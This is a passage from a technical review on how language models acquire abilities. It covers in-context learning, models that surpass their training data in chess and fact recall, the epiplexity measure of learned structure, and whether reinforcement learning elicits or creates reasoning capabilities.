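| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same loss, but the margins of error overlap. The LSTM is stronger evidence, because it was at least 11 points more accurate than the two larger transformers despite a slightly higher loss. So even on text designed to reward the inference, the loss did not determine how well a network applied it to prompts, which is consistent with Proposition 3.1.

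The Bayesian account describes an ideal predictor, and real models may only approximate it. If a Bayesian learner gives the next ball from an urn a 70 per cent chance of being red, it must expect its estimate for the ball after that to average 70 per cent too. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate this requirement, known as the martingale property. That counts against the claim that they perform exact Bayesian inference, but training can also reward an approximation.

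The failure on new concepts is a more serious limit. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, classifies the retrieval of tasks seen in pretraining as in-distribution generalisation, meaning success on new examples of old tasks. The account of Xie and colleagues explains this retrieval, but not how a model could learn a task that its training text never contained.

### Bursty sequences and parallel phrases

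Words in natural text are bursty. A surname that is absent from most documents may occur twenty times in one. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested whether burstiness affects in-context learning. Each training sequence contained eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth picture for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In the bursty sequences, three of the eight pictures showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could also copy the label from the context.

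Memorising labels and learning in context give the same answer on a bursty sequence, so in-context learning does not change the loss there for a network that has memorised every label. Chan and colleagues tested which strategy a network had adopted by showing it characters it had never seen, labelled 0 or 1 at random, so that it could get the labels only from the context.

In-context learning became stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of characters went from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800, which made each one rarer. More variation among drawings of the same character also strengthened it, apparently because this hampered memorising more than copying. So did giving each character several possible labels, with one of them fixed for the length of a sequence. In that case, in-context learning is no longer neutral for the training loss but lowers it, because the network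 cannot predict the label from memory alone.

Most of these networks either memorised or learned in context, but large language models do both. Chan and colleagues obtained both in one network by making some characters much more common than others, with frequencies proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(\text{rank})^{\alpha}}$$

With α at 0, all characters were equally common and the network learned only in context. With a large α, it memorised the most common characters and lost the ability to learn in context. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, it did both well. Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

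Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never did better than chance on the new characters, whereas LSTMs had beaten transformers in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM happens to resemble the process that generated their text. Neither architecture is always the better in-context learner, so a claim about the learner's bias has to specify the data as well.

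Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for the source of in-context learning in real web text rather than in sequences of pictures and numbers. Web text rarely contains lists of worked examples, but it has many phrases that follow a similar template. In one example, "mortality rates again in 2015" is followed a little later by "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the later one better.

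Chen and colleagues took pairs of similarly structured phrases in the training text and replaced the last word of the later phrase with a random word. They continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text, then tested them on nine simple tasks with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Accuracy above chance fell by an average of 51 per cent, whereas replacing the same number of words at random places reduced it by about 2 per cent. Some of the pairs are plain repetitions, but when those were left intact, accuracy still fell by 38 per cent. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the models did as well as the controls, so they had kept the skills but lost some of the ability to infer from a prompt which one to use.

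Chen and colleagues say that the effect holds in larger models, but their figures show it shrinking from 71 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 to 38 per cent in the largest. Their method also penalises in-context learning as well as removing parallels, because a model that expects a parallel to continue will be wrong when the phrase ends in a random word. A model trained from the start on text without parallels might behave differently, but Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test this. Their search did find many places in natural text where an earlier phrase helps to predict a later one, on average 343 words or word fragments further on, and in those places training rewards the use of earlier examples.

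The data that gives rise to in-context learning need not be human language. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) claims that models of genetic sequences also learn in context. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that a model trained on short programs produced by self-play improved on all six of the paper's in-context tasks. Models trained on a fixed source of random programs showed little in-context learning. Those trained on strings from a random grammar were good at recalling associations but weak at most of the other tasks.

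### Learning a task that was not in the training data

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), a transformer has to discover a linear rule from examples. The rule is a hidden list of eight numbers, w, that turns each input x into an output y, with random noise added. The transformer is given up to 16 input-output pairs and has to predict the next output. It was trained on a fixed set of M rules, drawn at random and repeated with new inputs and noise.

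For this problem one can calculate two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor knows the M training rules and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here S<sub>i</sub> is the sum of the squared errors that rule w<sub>i</sub> makes on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The general predictor assumes that any rule is possible and uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

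$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

where X contains the example inputs and y the outputs.

A version with a single number shows why the general method is less accurate on the training rules. Suppose training used only two rules, y = x and y = 2x, with a noise variance of 0.25. A prompt gives ten examples, all with x = 1, and their outputs average 1.3. The memorising predictor estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, because a slope of 2 would make these outputs about 3,000 times less probable. The general predictor estimates 1.27. If the prompt came from one of the training rules, the slope is almost certainly 1, so the general predictor is off by 0.27. If it came from a new rule with a slope of 1.3, the general predictor is off by only 0.03, compared with 0.3 for the memorising one.

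The training loss and the test loss on fresh examples both measure error only on prompts from the M training rules, and the memorising predictor minimises both. A transformer that solves new regression problems as well as ridge regression does must therefore have a loss above the minimum, since a perfect minimiser would not have this capability.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new rules. With more training rules, they did better on new ones than that predictor would. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training rules, training on more examples of each rule made the transformer more like the memorising predictor, while above it, more examples made the transformer more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues write that the transformer learned new tasks "at the expense of not fully minimizing its training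 objective". This shortfall shrinks as the number of training rules grows, because the two ideal predictors make increasingly similar predictions.

Two results from Raventós and colleagues count against the explanation that the networks had simply not finished memorising. Training smaller networks for four times as long did not move their threshold, and the transformers did better on new tasks than a memorising predictor with a deliberately blurred memory of the rules. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while making a small network deeper or wider raised it. These changes did not alter the task or its perfect minimiser, so the explanation has to include the learner and how it trains.

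However, the new tasks were linear rules drawn from the same distribution as the training rules, so they were not very new. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the general point that in-context learning cannot work on tasks wholly unrelated to those in pretraining.

### An ability that fades

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after half a million steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Making the network deeper did not prevent this. Using more characters slowed the decline, and moderately unequal character frequencies delayed it.

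Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking, since the network moves from a general method to stored answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the general method in both cases, and in their experiments it seemed to stop the fading. This fits the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues.

According to *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), one reason for the fading is that a network uses the context for characters it has seldom seen, but eventually sees enough examples to memorise those as well. If memory then gives better predictions, the network relies on it instead. This doesn't explain why in-context learning should fade when the context always contains the answer and both strategies could in theory do equally well.

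Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined that case in a two-layer transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. The network was given two labelled pictures and then a third showing the same character as one of them. It ended up with a hybrid strategy. It had memorised which label belongs to each of 12,800 characters, but used this to choose between the two labels in the context, and did little better than chance when the right label was not there.

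In-context learning and this hybrid used mostly the same mechanism. In both, the second layer found the right label in the context and copied it to the output. The first layer differed: during in-context learning, it passed information about each picture to the label that followed. Later it stopped doing so, and the second layer selected labels by their memorised association with the character. Giving earlier versions of the network the final version's second layer hardly changed their behaviour.

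The two strategies therefore competed for the first layer and cooperated in building the second. To test the cooperation, Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that training rewarded only in-context learning. The network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. Even a second layer from a network trained purely on the hybrid strategy worked, if they took it from the middle of training, before it had become too specialised.

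They conclude that in-context learning appeared because it was useful, lay close to the route towards the hybrid strategy, and was faster to learn. By a rough calculation, guessing among 12,800 labels gives a loss of 9.46 nats, while choosing at random between the two labels in view gives 0.69. In-context learning can remove most of that 0.69 early in training, so it is rewarded then, but it no longer reduces the loss once the network has memorised the characters. In-context learning can also be both rewarded and a by-product. Training rewarded it in this network, but the network could reach it quickly only because another strategy was building half of the machinery it needed.

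In-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas the hybrid strategy matches a drawing to a fixed label, which may be easier. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the two drawings identical, and in-context learning no longer faded, as predicted from the analysis. The same change worked in a 12-layer network.

### Loss against complexity

A single trade-off between loss and complexity may explain both the threshold and the fading. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on three kinds of problem, including linear regression and guessing the contents of an urn from a sample of balls. In all three, the networks moved between a memorising and a general predictor, depending on the number of tasks and how long they were trained. They describe training as weighing the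 two predictors by their loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has the lower loss but becomes more complex with every additional task. As training goes on, its lower loss counts for more.

When networks train on few tasks, memorising wins early. With more tasks, the general predictor leads at first, then fades as memorising takes over. With very many, the general predictor still leads when training stops. A formula with three adjustable constants predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to set the constants. Like the penalty for large weights in the arithmetic experiments, a preference for simplicity makes the general predictor the better choice overall, even though its loss is higher.

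Wurgaft and colleagues also found that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. If memorising always takes over eventually, the threshold should rise with longer training. But the threshold did not change when Raventós and colleagues gave their small networks four times as much training, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction.

### From small networks to language models

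All the evidence given here that in-context learning can fade or increase the loss comes from small networks trained on artificial data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) includes larger models, Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, in a study of when induction heads appear. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, and many researchers consider them central to in-context learning. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt as showing signs that, in larger language models, a strategy formed early in training can influence a later one.

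There is also a reason to expect language models to differ from the regression networks. General in-context learning raised the training loss there because the same rules kept recurring. If every training sequence had used a new rule, ridge regression would have minimised the loss, and the objective would have rewarded the ability. Text is somewhere in between. Some of its tasks recur constantly, such as giving a person's nationality, but new documents keep introducing unfamiliar names, notations and formats. A model that reads most documents only once or a few times has to predict these from the context, and it lowers its loss by doing so. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, so it is uncertain how much of the ability is rewarded and how much is a by-product.

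Xie and colleagues showed that the objective explains why a model learns to recognise tasks from examples when those tasks recur in the text. The objective's reward for this depends on the data, because earlier examples would not help the model predict text without shared topics or parallel phrases. The share of rare and new items then affects whether the model can rely on memory instead of the context. The training process, rather than the objective, has to explain which of two equally good strategies a network adopts, how long it keeps the one it learned first, and why it may use a general method when memorising would lower the loss further.

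In language models, using earlier examples is mostly a capability that the objective rewards. Extending it to prompts unlike anything in the training text, such as talkie's Python problems, is better described as a by-product.

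## Can a model become better than the data it was trained on?

Some models trained only to imitate chess players play better than all of the players they imitate. One would expect them to play about as well as those players do on average, and no better than the best of them, because a model that perfectly minimises next-token loss reproduces its training text, including the mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect this limit, because it can reward winning rather than imitation.

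### Chess models that outplay their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model trained only on games between players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

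The result depended on how the models picked their moves. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable option. In the usual form, an option with probability p<sub>i</sub> is chosen with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the model samples from its own predictions unchanged. As T approaches zero, it almost always takes the top option.

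With T at 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. One figure in the paper puts the model limited to 1000 nearer 1450, but a player rated 1450 should still score about 93 per cent against an opponent rated 1000. The ratings come from 300 games per model against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, all rated above 1500, so nobody tested the models directly against players like those they had imitated.

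Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to compare the moves the model limited to 1000 made at low temperature with those it would have made at T = 1. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, as one would expect if weaker players play reasonably well until they make a serious blunder.

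The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the stronger players' moves differed less in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Their measure of variety covers mainly openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once in the data. The other two models also levelled off near 1500, so a small network playing without a board may instead have reached its own limit. Training a larger network on the same games would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

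### How averaging removes errors

Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the right move, A, 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the first plays B, the second C and the third D. A model that predicts their moves perfectly, without knowing who is playing, gives A a probability of 0.4 and B, C and D 0.2 each.

| Temperature | Probability that the model plays A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
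| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the model is exactly as good as the players. At low temperature, it plays the right move almost every time, even though each player usually gets it wrong. Lowering the temperature works like a vote, which the right move wins because the players' errors are split among different wrong moves.

If all three players had the same bad habit, the model would give B a probability of 0.6, and lowering the temperature would make it play B every time, so it would do worse than its sources. The same would happen with the clerks who forget to carry and always reach the same wrong total.

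Zhang and colleagues prove both halves of this for an idealised model with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent. Write R for the average reward on the test positions, f<sub>i</sub> for the i-th expert and f<sub>max</sub> for a player that always takes the model's top choice. If each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer, the model at T = 1 earns the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest. The model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if

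$$R(f_{\max})>\max_i R(f_i)$$

Their proof uses a slightly different temperature formula, but both formulas settle on the top choice as T approaches zero.

The condition can hold even when most sources know very little. For example, ten players might face positions with 20 legal moves, of which one is right. Each player knows the right move in a different tenth of the positions and guesses in the rest, so each is right 14.5 per cent of the time. In any position, the average of the players gives the right move a probability of 0.145 and each wrong move 0.045, so a model that picks the most probable move is always right. The errors have to vary, but they don't have to come from different people, so a single player is enough if that player's errors are random.

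In this idealised case, the objective, the data and the sampling rule explain the whole improvement. Minimising the loss on these players' moves produces their average, and sampling from that average at low temperature produces strong play. Only one set of predictions minimises the loss, so no inductive bias is needed to choose between solutions. The grade of the ability also depends on the sampling rule, which Harding and Sharadin count among the background conditions of a capability. Strong play at T = 1 is a loss-costly capability, because a model whose own predictions gave A a probability of 0.84 would have a loss 0.5 nats higher on these players' moves. At low temperature, the perfect minimiser plays well without any increase in its loss.

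In real chess, most positions are new after about fifteen moves, so the model can't rely on a majority vote among players who faced the same position. It has to treat similar positions alike, and its inductive bias determines which positions count as similar. Zhang and colleagues mapped the network's internal states and found that positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together, which is some evidence of useful grouping. They also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

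### Knowledge from several sources

A model can also surpass the people it learned from when they write mostly about what they know best. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly but only 20 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 55 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field, a model that reproduces the text perfectly is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76 per cent, of the time. It beats both of them even at T = 1, because most of the text on each subject comes from the person who knows it better.

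For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

where r is a source's average reward on question x and g is the probability that the source wrote the text in which x appears. In other words, people must tend to write more about the questions they answer better. The method can work even if all the non-experts share a misconception, which would defeat a simple vote if they were in the majority.

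Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated experts who wrote about a network of facts on fictional people and places. When 100 experts each had 20 per cent of the facts right and made independent errors, a fine-tuned GPT-2 answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. In the selection experiments, each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, and the model's accuracy approached 100 per cent when enough experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

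Combining facts was much harder. If one expert knows who composed an anthem and another knows where that composer was born, neither can say where the anthem's composer was born. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned nearly all the single facts, along with 80,000 examples in which one expert had joined two facts. On questions that no expert could answer, it scored 34 per cent, while a shortcut that used only which names and relations occur together scored 20 per cent. Writing out the intermediate step raised the model's score to over 60 per cent, because it could then look up one known fact at a time.

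The training data contain no answers to the combined questions, so a model could memorise every example and still fail on all of them. Abreu and colleagues therefore appeal to a bias towards simple solutions. They argue that as the examples multiply, a reusable procedure for joining facts becomes simpler than a table of examples. Unlike removing errors, this route depends on how the learner generalises. The modest score without written steps suggests the bias is weak here.

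### Objects that the rule never mentions

In these studies, the right answers came from people or simulated experts who knew at least some of them. A model may also need concepts that play no part in producing its data. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. Only two rules determine each step. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. But recurring objects soon appear on the grid, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

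Someone could predict the grid after 1,000 steps by applying the rule 1,000 times. If they didn't have time, they could instead look for gliders and work out that each will be 250 squares further along its diagonal, unless it hits something. They would need to know about gliders, their speeds and their collisions, none of which are stated in the rule.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what such a predictor learns. They consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

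$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to specify the data using the program. The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the length of the program that minimizes the sum. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to a learner with this much time.

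The following invented figures are for predicting later grids from their starting positions, where the later grids contain a million cells in all.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits left to specify the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Track common objects | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |
| Track rare objects as well | 90,000 | 650,000 | 740,000 |
| Apply the rule at every step | 500 | 0 | 500 |

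If the time limit is too short to apply the rule at every step, the best program tracks common objects, and the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. With enough time to apply the rule, the epiplexity falls to 500 bits. An observer with less time therefore learns more structure than the process that generated the data contains. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity under any time limit, because no program predicts it better than a short one that guesses.

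A training objective rewards knowledge of gliders in this situation because that knowledge improves prediction. But the objective and the data alone would equally favour applying the rule. The explanation must also include the learner's limited computing power, which makes the longer program the best one available.

Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence. The definition requires that two observers need equally complex programs for a single step, but that over many steps the observer with less time needs a longer program, by an ever-growing amount. They instead offer experiments on a simpler system, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours.

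### Measuring structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler estimate works like excess description length, except that it compares the loss on each new piece of data, Z<sub>i</sub>, with the loss of the final model, P<sub>M</sub>, on that same piece instead of its average loss on new examples:

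$$S\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right]$$

On a graph, this is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the average losses over five successive blocks of a million tokens are 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits per token, the area above the final 4 is 10 million bits. The area is zero for noise and small for a short repeating pattern, because the loss on the pattern drops to zero almost immediately.

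This calculation is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not give an upper bound, and because the short program it implies might take too long to run. A stricter method trains a student network on text sampled from a series of teacher networks and adds up the KL divergence between teacher and student. It takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data similarly.

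Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three cellular automaton rules. The networks quickly learned rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, but made no progress on rule 30, whose behaviour is highly irregular. Under rule 54, where moving objects form and collide, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was highest. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the generating rule does not reliably indicate how much a network can learn from its output.

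They then used rule 54 to look for the effect described in the Game of Life. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the rows in between. As computing power increased, the direct predictors improved and their epiplexity at first rose. Past a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out the steps suddenly gave a much shorter total description, and the epiplexity fell sharply, as expected if these networks had found the short solution of applying the rule repeatedly. The description lengths fit the account well, but they do not show that the direct predictors represented moving objects.

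A different experiment shows more clearly that prediction can require a skill the data's source never used. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the chance that each symbol follows another. The network saw part of the table and then the sequence. To predict well, it had to read the visible entries and estimate the hidden ones from earlier symbols, whereas the program only had to look entries up. The network's final loss matched that of an ideal predictor that used both strategies, and epiplexity was higher than when all or none of the table was visible. Estimating the hidden entries is a rewarded capability, like factoring the products in Yudkowsky's list, but the network could learn this one.

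### Worse loss and better transfer

Finzi and colleagues argue that these larger internal programs contain parts that a network can reuse on new tasks. They tested this with chess games written in two orders. In one, the moves came before the final board, so the network could work out the board by following the moves. In the other, the board came first, and the network had to predict the moves that led to it.

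A predictor with unlimited computing power would have the same total loss in either order, because the two versions contain the same information. The real networks had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity on the board-first version, once they had enough computing power for the difference to appear. After fine-tuning, both networks did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the board-first network was significantly better at judging how far ahead one side was, a task further from its original training.

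So a model with a worse training loss can be more useful. This is consistent with the work of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss closely predicts test scores but that the relation shifts when the training data change. A narrower explanation than epiplexity may be enough. Both new tasks start from a written board, and only the board-first network had practised using one to predict what followed.

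Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity "does not guarantee better generalization to any specific task". It measures how much structure a model has learned, and that structure may be irrelevant to the task. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, showed this with two artificial datasets. One had an elaborate background pattern but seldom contained the clue needed for a later task, while the other had a simpler background and nearly always contained the clue. The elaborate dataset scored higher on a measure of total learned structure in all three training runs, but in two of them the network trained on the simpler dataset did better on the task after the background changed.

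The general objection is sound, but the experiment is only an indirect test of epiplexity. Li scored each dataset by the lowest validation loss the network reached, counting lower loss as more structure. In the chess experiment, epiplexity was higher where the loss was also higher, so ranking datasets by loss can give a different order from ranking them by epiplexity.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called the link between epiplexity and generalisation "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper. They trained a small model on each of five sources, including web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. Epiplexity correlated strongly (0.88) with average accuracy on seven standard tests. However, five sources are very few, and some resemble the test questions more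 than others, which could produce part of the correlation.

Using epiplexity during training requires a running estimate, but *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither of the original methods naturally gives one for each batch with little compute. Su and colleagues instead predicted how the loss on each source would fall, and chose more text from the sources they expected to add most to the epiplexity. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 43.3 per cent accuracy on ten tests, compared with 42.8 for the best existing selection method and 42.2 without selection.

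They also had GPT-2 generate its own training text and rewarded it for text that raised the epiplexity. A copy trained on this text became worse at predicting real writing, but after fine-tuning it scored 2.8 points higher on a set of seven language tasks. Training on text from an unmodified GPT-2, with no reward for epiplexity, raised the score by 2.1 points. Most of the 2.8-point gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and the original model's score on that task had a standard deviation of 9.5 points across only three runs. These results are therefore weak evidence that a model can improve by learning from its own output.

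## Does reinforcement learning produce abilities it never rewarded?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, while reinforcement learning can reward it for being right, even if nobody wrote the answer down. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker sets the reward by checking the model's answer to a mathematics problem against a key, or by running the model's program on test cases. GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, samples several answers to the same problem, then makes those that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable.

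The list of problems and the checker show exactly what this kind of reinforcement learning rewarded. Habits that make right answers more frequent count as rewarded, so an ability that training never rewarded would have to be success at a kind of task that was not on the list. But the model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so an ability that seems to appear during this phase may have existed before it.

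### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce. They need the word "practically" because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens a probability above zero, including proofs too improbable to appear in practice. Whether a behaviour is accessible depends on the budget for samples, search and further training. Elicitation makes already accessible behaviour more frequent, while creation makes new behaviour accessible.

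Their argument uses a form of reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the starting model. Write p<sub>0</sub>(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and q(y|x) for the trained model's probability. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

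$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists use an expression of the same form for a system that minimises its free energy. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e<sup>1/β</sup>.

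| Chance of a right answer before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.000002% |

At β = 0.2, an answer that the starting model gave once in a hundred attempts becomes the trained model's usual answer. On a test that allows one attempt per problem, the score would rise from 1 to 60 per cent, although the starting model could already produce the answer. The one-in-a-trillion answer remains extremely unlikely at every setting, and in practice training could never reward it because it would never sample it.

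Li and Liu call the rare but reachable answers the tail of the distribution. Other behaviour lies behind barriers, their term for a series of unlikely intermediate steps that the model would have to get through. They argue that crossing a barrier takes more than reward, such as a search that retains promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that supply new information. They also argue that fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can create an ability, while reinforcement learning close to the starting model may only elicit one, contrary to the common view that reinforcement learning discovers and supervised fine-tuning merely imitates.

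Li and Liu's formula applies only to the prompts used in training. For any other prompt, the objective contains no reward or penalty. But the network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a reward for solving equations will also change how it answers questions about chemistry, in ways that depend on the learner's inductive bias. The formula therefore doesn't explain gains on unrewarded tasks, although Li and Liu's notion of accessible behaviour helps to classify those gains.

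### Accuracy against the number of attempts

Sampling a model many times before reinforcement learning shows whether it could already produce an answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues did this for mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts, with k as high as 1,024 in some tests.

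In a made-up example, a test has two problems. The starting model solves the easier one in 30 per cent of attempts and the harder one in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

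On every benchmark Yue and colleagues tested, the trained models led when k was small, and the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while pass@256 fell.

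The way GRPO compares answers may explain part of the fall. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, a sample of eight answers will be all wrong 85 per cent of the time. The eight answers then receive equal rewards, so training doesn't favour any of them, while updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights. When Yue and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem instead of eight, pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large k.

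A model can also reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these, with at least one valid solution for 24 and 23 problems respectively. The starting model also overtook the trained model with enough attempts on programming problems, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. The trained model's less varied output only partly explains this, because it still fell behind after the team raised its temperature to match the variety of the starting model's answers. The team also reports that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

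Fine-tuning on another model's solutions, by contrast, expanded what the model could do. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and the resulting model outperformed the original however many attempts each was given. Imitation added abilities because the solutions came from outside the model, as one would expect from Li and Liu's argument.

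These experiments are good evidence that the reinforcement learning of early 2025 mostly elicited abilities the starting model already had. They cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained at a larger scale would eventually overtake their starting models. *ProRL*, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) both claim that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that the starting model lacks.

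Part of this dispute is about the word "capability". Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success, and one success in a thousand attempts isn't reliable. By that definition, reinforcement learning that raises the success rate to 90 per cent has produced a capability, even if the model could already generate every sentence of the solution.

Greater reliability can also make whole tasks achievable. Suppose a task has many steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.

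| Steps in the task | Success if each step works 70% of the time | Success if each step works 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 36% |
| 100 | 1 in 3,000 trillion | 1 in 170 |

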